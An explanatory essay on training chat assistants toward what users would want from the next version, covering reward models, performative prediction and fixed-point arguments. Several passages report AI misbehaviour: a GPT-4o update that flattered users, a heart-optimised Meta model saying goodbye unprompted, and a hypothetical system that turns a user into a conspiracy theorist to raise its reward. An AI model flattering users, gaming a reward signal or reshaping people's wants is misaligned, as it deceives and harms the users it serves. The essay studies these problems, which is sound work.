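# Training an AI model on what users would want from its next version

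## How a model comes to shape the target it is trained on

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to write replies. Developers replace these models often. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch. Each trained and deployed state of a model is a *model version*, and developers train the next version partly on data they gather while people use the current one.

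A *preference target* specifies whose preferences the training should satisfy and under which conditions people should hold them. "What users prefer" is too vague to be one, because it could mean what today's users click on, what they would pick after a day's thought, or what they would want from the next version of the assistant. The last target is attractive because the next version is the one people will have to use. It is also peculiar, because what people want from an assistant depends partly on the assistants they have already used, and so does the evidence a developer uses to infer it.

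### One training round

Developers publish little about how they run this cycle, but *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta took the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025.

A round begins when Meta deploys the current version and logs people's conversations with it. Meta then filters the conversations for privacy and safety, discards near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Paid annotators read some of these conversations, or chat with the characters themselves, and choose the more engaging of two candidate replies. Developers ask for comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from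 human feedback (the usual name for this way of training).

The comparisons go into a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answer people prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Fitting the network means adjusting it until the answers annotators chose score higher. Adding ten points to every possible answer to a question would change none of the predictions, because they depend only on differences between scores. A high score is therefore evidence only that an answer would probably beat the others, not that anyone was happy with it.

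Meta then trains the next version against the reward model. The version writes several replies to a logged conversation, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Annotators then compare the new version with the old one. If the new one looks better, Meta runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one version or the other, typically with 10% of traffic on each, and compares their behaviour over a week. Of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch, seven increased engagement. If a version passes, Meta releases it to everyone and uses its conversations in the next round.

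Developers who want a good next version have a strong reason to train it on its predecessor's traffic. Lambert stresses that comparisons work best on answers from the model in training or a close relative, because models write differently. Nie and colleagues tested something similar by training two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth (how much people use the product, among those who use it at all).

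Many products collect judgements from their users as well as from paid annotators. Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, sometimes shows a user two responses side by side and asks them to pick one. According to Google's *Feedback* policy, the company records both responses, the choice and which model wrote the text. A thumbs-up button appears under every answer but collects less per click. Even so, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation when someone rates an answer from Claude, and OpenAI accepts rated conversations for training even from people who have otherwise opted out.

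Most users never click a feedback button, but some complain in the chat itself. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label remarks such as "thank you" and "revise it" as signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 multi-turn conversations between users and ChatGPT. About 12.8% of the conversations contained such a sign, and conversations with a complaint outnumbered those with a sign of satisfaction by about five to two. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to fit. The training comparison treated this new answer, which the user had never seen, as better than the one that drew the complaint.

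### Target, feedback data and evaluation data

The preference target is distinct from the feedback data and the evaluation data, though discussions of "training on user preferences" often confuse the three. *Feedback data* are the ratings, comparisons and usage records that developers use in training to infer what users prefer. *Evaluation data* are the prompts, judges and user tests they use to compare a new version with an old one. A developer can state the target well and still collect the wrong feedback or test for the wrong thing.

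OpenAI's account of how it updates ChatGPT fairly clearly separates the intended behaviour, the training signal and the evaluation. A public document, the Model Spec, sets out how the model should behave. Training uses a mix of reward signals as a proxy for that aim, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. Before release, the company runs automated tests and safety checks, has experts try the model by hand, and gives it to a small group of users, recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that flattered its users, then withdrew it within days. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The users in the small test liked the model too. The evaluation therefore gave little independent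 check on the feedback, because both depended on whether users liked an answer at the time.

At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji. They propose using the same model to train new versions and, alongside other checks, to block releases that would do worse. Across ten versions, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. Those versions had not been trained directly for hearts. When the researchers did train for hearts, the version that weighted them most heavily received 28% more, but the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had given no sign of leaving.

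Nie and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their twelfth version. Their reward model preferred it to its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual range, yet in the A/B test engagement depth fell by 2.9%. They caught it because the A/B test measured something other than the reward model's opinion. (Engagement was also Meta's stated goal for this product. Whether people *want* to spend more time with an AI character is a further question, and the A/B test could not answer it.)

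### Why a developer might aim at a counterfactual

A *counterfactual target* is a preference target that refers to what someone would want under conditions that may not hold, such as knowing that an answer was false or having used the new version for a month. A rating, by contrast, records what someone clicked under actual conditions.

Ratings have weaknesses that make the counterfactual tempting. They cover only the answers that people saw. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. Ratings also come from few people and few moments, and those moments are unrepresentative. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. Nie and colleagues found that users often ignore a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to stop asking. Many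 of those users, if asked, would presumably say that the question had helped. A target based on what they would say on reflection corrects this error in the raw count.

Nobody has rated the next version's answers yet, so any decision to ship it rests on some forecast of how people will respond to it. A target that mentions the next version only makes that forecast explicit.

Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, so somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate gives the developer room to substitute its own opinion for the user's. WildFeedback is a small-scale example. Its "preferred" answers are guesses at what would have satisfied a user who complained, and the check on them is rather weak. When GPT-4 compared answers against a checklist of the user's wishes, it agreed with human experts 57% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only 63% of the time. The heart predictor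 is far more accurate, but it only predicts a click. I don't think either result shows that developers can already estimate what users would want in any richer sense.

Neither result shows that developers can already estimate what users would want in any richer sense.

### Three routes from one version to the next one's target

*Exposure*, a user's experience of a model version, can change what that user wants, just as using any familiar product can. For example, someone who has used a chatty assistant for a year might pick the chattier of two answers, though they would have picked the terse one a year earlier. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, a help page for users upset by the loss of an older model, acknowledges that some people grow accustomed to a model's style and that losing it can be frustrating. The page offers customer-service advice and doesn't measure the size of the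 effect. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from his course on the subject, lists drift during and after labelling among the ways human preferences break the assumptions behind a single fixed reward.

A model version also affects which feedback is collected and what it contains, even if users' tastes don't change. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a ChatGPT user complains of having to choose between two wrong answers. The vote then goes to the less bad one, because the model never wrote the right answer. In another post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user describes deleting the chat whenever a comparison is requested, so their preferences are never counted. Logged conversations can also pass on old habits. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model so that it could not reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48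 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts.

Their reward models give a rough idea of how quickly feedback goes out of date. A model fitted on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 56 to 58% of the time on the three later batches, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model fitted in one round can therefore predict choices poorly in the next, which pushes developers to collect fresh comparisons each time, from the traffic of whichever version is then running. The drop does not show that users' tastes had changed, because the choices came from paid annotators working under deliberately stable guidelines, and new topics or new kinds of answer could also produce it.

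Finally, a version can change how its successor is evaluated. Once people discover that an assistant can draw, they start asking it for pictures, and those requests then appear in test sets sampled from recent traffic. Meta periodically refreshed its evaluation prompts from live traffic, and revised the questions it put to annotators as new abilities and faults appeared. The current version is also usually the standard of comparison. When OpenAI asks ChatGPT users "Which response do you prefer?" to test a possible replacement, the replacement has to beat what they have now, however good or bad that is. If a language model does the judging, it may favour its own writing, a bias that Shi and colleagues note in existing automated tests.

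The routes call for different remedies. Freezing the test prompts keeps the test from changing with the prompts users send, but the test gradually becomes less representative of what people ask. It also doesn't correct for preferences that have already changed. Better sampling would include people who delete the chat, but they have also been using the current version, which may have shaped their preferences too.

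### The question

Suppose a developer trains the next version of a model on what users would want from it. What users would want may depend on what they are used to, and after release they will be used to the new version. But that version does not exist until this training has produced it, so it is unclear whether the developer has a definite target to aim at.

How a model shapes its target depends on how users respond to it. Suppose that answers differ only in length. If users want 200 words whatever they have been reading, the target is 200 words, and it doesn't matter that the target refers to the next version. If users instead come to want whatever length they are used to, any length will be what they want once they are used to it, so the developer can't use the target to choose a length. A third possibility is that the assistant can write only long or short answers and users tire of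 either, so that long answers make them want short ones and vice versa. Then no version would give users what they would want from it.

Learning theorists study this kind of loop, in which deploying a model changes the data it is meant to fit, as performative prediction. The developer has to define the target before their results can apply. In the toy case, users judged the new version after getting used to it. If the developer instead asks what today's users, with their current habits, would want from the next version, the new version's effect on their tastes no longer changes the target.

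## Four things that "what the user would want from the next version" can mean

To train the next version on what a user would want from it, a developer first has to decide whether to ask the user as she is now, as she would be without the current version, or as she will be once she is used to the next one. The developer also has to decide whether "the next version" means a finished candidate that she can try or whatever the training ends up producing. Finally, the developer needs a standard for judging the result, because the new version could give her what she wants and still leave her worse off, for example by making her want more warmth and then supplying it.

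More ratings won't settle these choices. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related difficulty in clinical-trial terms. The pair of responses a person sees is the treatment, her choice is the outcome, and she has a potential choice for every pair she might have seen. Exposure to the assistant can be treated the same way. What she would choose after a year with the assistant and what she would choose after a year without it may both be facts about her, but the developer can observe only one.

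### Four readings

Let h be the warmth of a version, and let w(h) be the warmth that users want once they are used to that version. The function w(h) is the *response map*. Let L(h, w) be the loss of a user who wants w and gets h, where a lower loss is better. The phrase then has at least four readings:

- Under the *unexposed reading*, the target is what someone would want with no influence from the assistant. If h = 0 stands for no influence, this is the h that minimises L(h, w(0)).
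- Under the *present-user reading*, the target is what users want now, after living with the current version c. This is the h that minimises L(h, w(c)).
- Under the *self-consistent reading*, the target is a version that its own users would choose. This is a warmth s for which h = s minimises L(h, w(s)).
- Under the *best-outcome reading*, the target is the version that scores best on the preferences it produces. This is the h that minimises L(h, w(h)).

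The self-consistent and best-outcome readings are easy to confuse because both concern people who have got used to the new version. In the self-consistent reading, those people compare versions while their tastes stay fixed, whereas in the best-outcome reading, the developer compares versions and lets their tastes change with each one.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines both ideas exactly for predictive models. In one example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A *stable point* is a model that no other model would beat on the data produced by deploying the first. A *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest average error when each model is tested on the data produced by deploying it.

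Their framework has no place for the unexposed reading because, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) points out, it leaves out the case in which nobody deploys a model. That case matters for chat assistants because someone who has used a cold assistant for a year may want more warmth than someone who has never used any assistant. Letting h = 0 stand for no influence is a simplification.

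*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for an AI system whose user's preferences change. The "initial reward" objective evaluates everything by the preferences the user starts with, which gives the present-user reading if the starting point is today. The "natural shifts" objective uses the preferences the user would have developed without the system. This improves on a simple snapshot of the unexposed user, since people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The "real-time reward" objective evaluates each moment by the user's preferences at that moment, which resembles the best-outcome reading. None of the eight objectives requires that a system's own users would choose that system.

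### The warmth example

Suppose users exposed to warmth h come to want

w = 3 + 0.5h

so the feedback strength b is 0.5: each extra point of warmth in the version raises what users want by half a point. The current version has h = 8. A user's loss is

(h − w)² + 2w

The squared term measures the mismatch between what she gets and what she wants. The term 2w measures the harm from depending on warmth, such as feeling worse on days when she can't use the assistant.

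For a user whose want is already fixed, 2w is the same whichever version she gets. Only the mismatch depends on the version, and it is zero when h = w, so she picks the version that matches her want. That is enough to work out three of the answers:

- Unexposed: w = 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, so the target is 3.
- Present-user: w = 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7, so the target is 7.
- Self-consistent: the version must equal the want it produces, so h = 3 + 0.5h. Then 0.5h = 3, and the target is 6.

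For the best-outcome reading w moves with h, so the developer has to put the response map into the loss before minimising:

(h − 3 − 0.5h)² + 2(3 + 0.5h)
= (0.5h − 3)² + 6 + h
= 0.25h² − 2h + 15
= 0.25(h − 4)² + 11

The square is never negative, so the loss is lowest at h = 4, where it is 11. The same formula gives every other version's long-run loss, once its users have settled into the wants it produces.

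| Reading | Version | What its users come to want | Mismatch, squared | Cost of dependence | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 9 | 11.25 |
| Present-user | 7 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 13 | 13.25 |
| Self-consistent | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Best-outcome | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Keeping the current version would give a loss of 15, so all four improve on it by this standard. But present users would rank them very differently on release day. They still want 7, so their loss that day would be 14 with version 7, 15 with version 6, 23 with version 4 and 30 with version 3. In a side-by-side test, they would pick version 7, which has the highest long-run loss of the four.

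How long the developer waits before asking therefore matters too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model users' preferences as moving part of the way towards the average of the model's new output after each retraining. At their equilibrium, neither the model nor the preferences change any further, so it is a self-consistent answer with slow-moving tastes.

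Suppose that in the warmth example, what users want moves half the remaining distance to its settled level each month. Someone moved from version 8 to version 4 wants 7 at first, 6 after a month and 5.5 after two. Her loss falls from 23 to 16 and then to 13.25. With version 7 it would have been 14, then about 13.6, then about 13.4. Version 4 is worse at one month and slightly better at two, so it would lose a week-long A/B test like Meta's.

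Experiments suggest that first impressions of warmth can mislead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials that varied how strongly an AI system tried to form a bond with its users. People found the relationship-seeking system gratifying at first, but its appeal wore off with repeated use. They liked a relationship-avoiding one more over time. This supports asking people again later. It also counts against the straight line in the example, where more warmth always makes people want more of it.

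### Why the version users would choose may not be the best one for them

The version with the best outcome leaves its users unsatisfied. People used to version 4 want version 5, and if the developer gives them 5, they will come to want 5.5. The developer can keep the loss at 11 only by refusing its users' sincere requests. At version 6, nobody asks for a change, but everyone is slightly worse off by the chosen standard.

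Economists have found the same split in decisions about insurance. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) models people who feel an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to what they recently expected. Suppose someone can pay $55 to insure against a 50% chance of having to pay $100. If she expected to pay nothing, she declines. If she had planned to buy the insurance, the $55 no longer feels like a loss, and going without it would give her an even chance of ending up $45 worse off or $55 better off than planned. If losses weigh about twice as much as gains, she buys the insurance.

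Kőszegi and Rabin define two equilibria. In the first, which corresponds to the self-consistent reading, a person takes her expectations as given and does what she expected to do. In the second, which corresponds to the best-outcome reading, she picks the option that is best once her expectations have adjusted to it. They use the second for decisions that people commit to long in advance. In some cases, a person would be better off expecting to buy insurance but would always skip the expense at the last minute unless she had committed herself. Version 4 has the same problem, except that the developer makes the commitment for the user, which is harder to justify.

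A self-consistent version is easy to defend with data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly explains that the data a stable predictor produces cannot show that it isn't optimal. But such a version can still be a bad choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points arrive at the worst model, judged on the data it produces.

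Even when people's settled choices are perfectly regular, a developer can't assume that they express a single deeper preference that a self-consistent version would satisfy. Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, examined a similar question about consumers whose past purchases shape their current tastes. He gave a counterexample to an earlier conjecture about a long-run utility function, which such consumers' settled choices would maximise. In his model, this function exists only under a special condition.

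### Reversing the cost of dependence

Now suppose that wanting warmth is good for people. Perhaps the users are isolated, and those who come to want warmth from the assistant also become more willing to accept it from friends. The loss becomes (h − w)² − 2w, and the same substitution gives

(0.5h − 3)² − 6 − h = 0.25(h − 8)² − 13

The best-outcome target moves from 4 to 8. The other three stay at 3, 7 and 6, because a user whose want is fixed still picks the version that matches it. If the extra term is kw, the best-outcome target is 6 − k, which equals the self-consistent target only when k is zero, that is, when the developer counts only unmet wants. A developer who is unsure whether k is 2 or −2 can't tell whether to halve the current version's warmth or leave it alone.

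Developers can't estimate k from the comparisons they collect, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. When a user compares two versions at one moment, her want is the same whichever she picks, so kw cancels out. The comparisons can therefore show that she wants 7, but not whether wanting 7 is good for her. To learn that, the developer would need other evidence, such as how people fare after months with cooler and warmer versions, and a view about what counts as faring well.

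Carroll and colleagues make a similar point with a user called Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob at first never wants to see this content, but once converted he always does. The system therefore loses 100 points the first time it shows him the content and gains 100 each time after that. If it maximises its total points over more than two steps, it converts him. Most readers will object to this, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. The mathematics of how wants change therefore doesn't determine which wants should count, a question covered in a later section.

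A scoring rule can also contain an extra term that nobody chose. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster predicts a coin flip, and the forecast shifts the odds. A feature X is +1 or −1. The forecast probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The forecaster chooses θ to minimise the average squared error. If the forecast had no effect, the best θ would be μ. The stable point is μ/(1 − ε), and the performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε).

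With μ and ε both at 0.2, these three values are 0.2, 0.25 and about 0.33. When X is +1, the stable forecast gives heads a 75% chance, which is correct. The performative optimum forecasts 83%, but the true chance is about 77%. The less accurate forecast has the lower squared error because squared error also includes the coin's randomness, and overstating the odds makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A satisfaction score might similarly favour an assistant that makes its users easier to please.

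### People with no view, and people who guess

The unexposed reading is hard to apply to someone who has never used an assistant, though she is the person it concerns. She wants help with a tax form and may have no view about versions or warmth. If the developer ranks versions based on that wish, the ranking depends partly on the developer's idea of good help. She may have no answer to a comparison until someone shows her the two options, but the potential-outcomes framework requires her to have an answer to every comparison. Showing her the options is a small exposure, and a different demonstration might lead to a different answer. If her answers range from 2 to 4 depending on the demonstration, the unexposed target is also a range.

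The developer could instead infer the missing answer from people who do use assistants. If users of version 8 want 7 and users of version 4 want 5, a straight line through the two points gives 3 at h = 0. But this assumes that the line continues down to no assistant, and there may be no one who wants 3. Recruiting people who have avoided assistants wouldn't fully solve the problem, since they may have avoided them for reasons related to warmth. The self-consistent and best-outcome readings depend less on this guess, because they concern people who have used a version.

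They do require the developer to know what people will want later, and people's own predictions of this are unreliable. *Predicting Hunger*, a paper on appetite and choice, describes how people usually start from their current desires and adjust for expected changes in circumstances. It cites the economist George Loewenstein's argument that people weigh their current tastes heavily even when those tastes are poor guides to future ones.

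The warmth example shows how this would bias the target. Suppose present users, who want 7, are asked what they would want after getting used to a version of warmth h. The correct answer is 3 + 0.5h. If they give their current taste half the weight, they will instead predict

0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.5h) = 5 + 0.25h

A developer looking for a version that matches its users' predicted wants would solve h = 5 + 0.25h and get about 6.7, but the true self-consistent answer is 6. Users who ignored the coming change would say 7 for every version, and the developer would unknowingly return to the present-user reading. It would be more reliable to give some users a candidate version for several months and then ask what they want. But the developer would have to build the candidate first, and the answers would describe only the wants that this candidate produced.

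### Wanting the best version and wanting a particular one

If a user says she wants the best next version, this could be true in two ways. She might want whichever version is best (a want *de dicto*, under a description), or she might want a particular version (a want *de re*, about the thing itself). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* illustrates the difference with a sentence from W. V. Quine, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy", which could mean that Ralph believes there are spies or that he suspects a particular person.

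One test is to swap in another name for the same thing. If she wants version 4, she still wants it when someone calls it "the cool one". But if she wants the best version and version 4 happens to be the best, it doesn't follow that she wants version 4. She may never have heard of it, or may have tried it and disliked it. By the original standard, version 4 would get a penalty of 23 on release day, against 14 for version 7. So she can want the best version and reject it when she sees it, without contradicting herself.

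"The next version" is ambiguous in the same way. In the encyclopedia's example, the person who is the shortest spy might never have become a spy, although the shortest spy, whoever it is, must be one. Likewise, the model that becomes the next version might never have shipped. A user can form a view about a particular model by trying a finished candidate, but before training she can only have wishes about whatever turns out to be the next version, such as that it be more honest or remember her projects. Those wishes guide training, but many different models could satisfy them.

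Side-by-side comparisons therefore record which particular answers users want, while the self-consistent and best-outcome targets are descriptions, and finding the version that fits either one requires knowing the response map. A developer that ships version 7 because it won the comparisons can't claim on that basis to have given users the best version. It also can't justify shipping version 4 by saying that users asked for the best version, unless users share its standard for "best". If users think that wanting warmth is good for them, version 8 is the one that fits their request.

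The developer could tell users that version 4 will seem cold for a couple of months but should leave them better off afterwards. Some would then want version 4 in particular. Others might reply that they don't see their liking for warmth as a drawback, in which case they never wanted "the best version" in the developer's sense.

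## When the self-reference is a real circle

A sceptic could argue that the self-consistent target, a version that its own users would choose, is ill defined. The argument has three premises:

1. The target is whatever users of the next version will want.
2. What they will want depends on how that version behaves.
3. Training on the target determines how that version behaves.

The target is defined in terms of itself. To find it, the developer has to know how the next version will behave, and the developer can't know that without already having the target.

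The best-outcome reading avoids this problem because the developer can score each possible version separately, without knowing which one will ship, and then pick the one with the lowest loss.

### How far the premises hold

Premise 2 fails under the present-user reading, because what users want now doesn't depend on what the developer builds next. The circle could return if the developer published plans for a much cooler assistant and people got used to the idea before release, because what they wanted would then already depend on the next version.

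Premise 3 is usually only partly true, because training rarely follows a preference target exactly. Suppose that safety rules and everything else in training would by themselves produce a warmth of 2, and that the target gets 40% of the weight. Then

h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (3 + 0.5h) = 2.4 + 0.2h

and the solution is h = 3. Users of version 3 want 4.5, so the target has a definite value and the version misses it. An extra point of warmth now feeds back into training as 0.2 of a point instead of 0.5. If the developer ignored the target and shipped version 2 regardless, users would want 4, and there would be no circle at all. The circle is tightest for a developer that is good at giving users what they want.

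Even if all three premises hold, the target may still be well defined. When training follows the target exactly, the warmth example gives h = 3 + 0.5h. This definition is circular because h is on both sides, but it has exactly one solution, 6. To prove that a circular target is ill defined, the sceptic has to show that the response map leaves no answer or more than one.

### Two versions, A and B

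The simplest case has two possible versions, A and B. Everyone gets the same one, and everyone responds to it in the same way. There are then only four possible response maps:

| Users of A come to want | Users of B come to want | Versions that their own users would choose |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | B | B |
| A | B | A and B |
| B | A | neither |

In the top two rows users want the same version whatever they have, and the target is as definite as anyone could ask.

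In the third row, people come to want whichever version they have, so both versions satisfy the target and the target can't help the developer choose between them. The developer could also defend either choice afterwards with accurate user surveys.

In the last row, users of A come to want B and users of B come to want A, so neither version satisfies the target. These facts don't contradict each other, but they make it impossible to follow the instruction to ship the version that its own users would choose.

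Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, builds a model around a similar contrast. His "trackers" do what they expect most other people to do, like depositors in a bank run, and his "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road. Expectations are self-fulfilling when everyone is a tracker, and the group has a stable equilibrium when there are enough hermits. Drivers can reach one by dividing themselves between two roads until neither is worth switching to. A developer that ships one version to everyone can't split its choice this way (though it could choose between A and B at random), which is why the last row of the table differs.

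Real users would also differ. Suppose 51% come to want whichever version they have, 49% come to want the other one, and the developer follows the majority. Then A and B both satisfy the target. If the percentages are reversed, neither does. So a small change in who uses the product can change the number of versions that satisfy the target from two to none.

### A circle and a chain

Developers usually train version t + 1 on preferences that people formed while using version t. This is a chain in time, and it isn't circular, because the preferences exist before the training starts. It amounts to applying the present-user reading again in every round. If training follows those preferences exactly, the warmth of each version is

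h(t + 1) = w(h(t))

whereas the circle requires h = w(h) for a single version.

The chain always has a next step. Starting from a warmth of 8 in the warmth example, it goes to 7, 6.5, 6.25 and so on towards 6, which is also the solution of the circle. If the versions settle down and the response map has no jumps, the warmth they approach must reproduce itself, so it solves the circle.

But a chain may never settle. Suppose users tire of warmth, so that w = 12 − h. The circle still has exactly one answer, 6, because 12 − 6 = 6. A chain from version 8 goes to 4, then back to 8, and so on, never getting closer to 6. With the A and B of the last row, the chain also alternates between the two versions forever. In each round, the developer can truthfully report that it built what users wanted at the time, but users want something else once they have it.

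### The 1954 argument about public predictions

Social scientists had already met this problem in forecasting. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and make it wrong. If the forecaster published a new forecast that allowed for their reaction, people would react to that one too, and so on.

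Two papers answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which can't affect what happens, from a public one, which can, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Similarly, a forecast of users' wants changes nothing if the developer keeps it private, but training the next version on it is like publishing it, because people then use the resulting model.

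If x is the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R(x) is the outcome after people have seen it, the forecast is correct when R(x) = x. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses a drawing to prove that such a forecast exists. The drawing is a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of R runs from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal because no outcome is below 0, and it ends on or below the diagonal because no outcome is above 1. If R is continuous, meaning the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

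The proof works only if the range is bounded. If users always want one point more warmth than they have, then w = h + 1, and no version satisfies them. If the scale stops at 10, version 10 satisfies them, but only because they can't ask for more. A developer should be suspicious of a self-consistent answer at the end of a scale, since it may reflect where the scale stops more than what users want.

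The proof also doesn't describe a way of finding the answer. The philosopher Roger Buck read it as describing a series of corrected forecasts that gradually catches up with people's reactions. In their reply, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake. A model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) can be used to show why it matters. In this model, a confident election forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, so the more extreme the forecast, the closer the true probability moves to 50%. Take a candidate who would certainly win if nobody published a forecast. With a published forecast x, her true chance of winning is

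1 − 2(x − ½)²

If the forecaster says 100%, her chance falls to 50%. If the forecaster then says 50%, her chance returns to 100%. A forecast of about 81% would be accurate, but correcting the forecast after each error doesn't lead to it. Even a forecaster who starts at 80% moves to 82%, then 79.5%, then 82.6%, and the swings keep growing.

To publish 81% straight away, the forecaster would have to know R, which includes, as Palacio-Vera points out, how far people will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast could therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. He also reports Kurt Rothschild's 1964 result about farm prices, which can swing from season to season because farmers plant according to the price they expect. The swings died down with perfect public forecasts under certain stability conditions, but the price never reached equilibrium when the forecasts were imperfect.

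Economists have disagreed about how much the 1954 result covers. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

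### How a sharp threshold breaks the proof

The proof also requires R to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 10. Users find any version below 5 cold and come to want 8, and they find any version at 5 or above cloying and come to want 2. No version satisfies its own users. On the drawing, the curve jumps at 5 from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

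The number of versions that satisfy their users depends on the direction of the jump. If users of versions below 5 come to want 2 and users of versions 5 and above come to want 8, then versions 2 and 8 both satisfy their users. These two thresholds behave like the last two rows of the A and B table.

Making the threshold slightly less sharp restores an answer. Suppose the warmth users want falls in a straight line from 8 to 2 as the model's warmth rises from 4.9 to 5.1. A version with a warmth of exactly 5 then satisfies its users, but one with a warmth of 4.95 makes them want 6.5. The answer is therefore of little use to a developer that can't control warmth to within a few hundredths of a point.

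Critics of Simon's proof have doubted that people respond continuously. John Barrow wrote in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete things like choices. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions a similar objection by Henshel, that continuous reactions are a poor description of social life and so the theorem rarely applies. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that the burden of Simon's proof isn't really mathematical. This seems right in one respect, since a theorem can't establish whether people's reactions are continuous.

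Still, probabilities can change smoothly even when choices don't. *Fixed points and free will*, an online essay, describes an agent that is told how likely it is to take each action. If the agent chooses at random, with probabilities that vary continuously with what it hears, some prediction will remain correct after the agent hears it. Large groups can also smooth out individual jumps. Suppose each user switches from wanting a warmth of 8 to wanting 2 at a sharp threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 4 and 6. As the model's warmth rises from 4 to 6, the average want falls steadily from 8 to 2. At a warmth of 5, the average want is also 5.

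This makes the proof work, but it can give users a version that none of them want. With version 5, half of them want 8 and half want 2, so everyone is three points away from what they want. Version 5 is self-consistent only if the developer has defined the target as the average of what users want, or as the version with the smallest average squared mismatch.

Whether the critics' objection applies also depends on what the developer can change. A developer that can adjust warmth by small degrees is in roughly the situation Simon assumed. One that has to choose between two finished candidates is in the situation Barrow described, however smoothly its users respond. (If a forecaster can randomise, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that bounded outcomes are enough and that continuity is unnecessary.)

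### Revising a guess

The philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed a general way to handle circular definitions in their 1993 book *The Revision Theory of Truth*. Orilia and Varzi, reviewing the book in *Truth and Circular Definitions*, describe its basic thesis as the claim that many central concepts are inherently circular, so standard theories of definition can't fully explain them. Gupta and Belnap treat a circular definition as a rule for revising guesses. You start with a guess about what falls under the concept, use the definition to revise it, and repeat. You then check which verdicts become fixed whatever guess you started with.

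Truth is their main example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) explains how the method works on three kinds of case:

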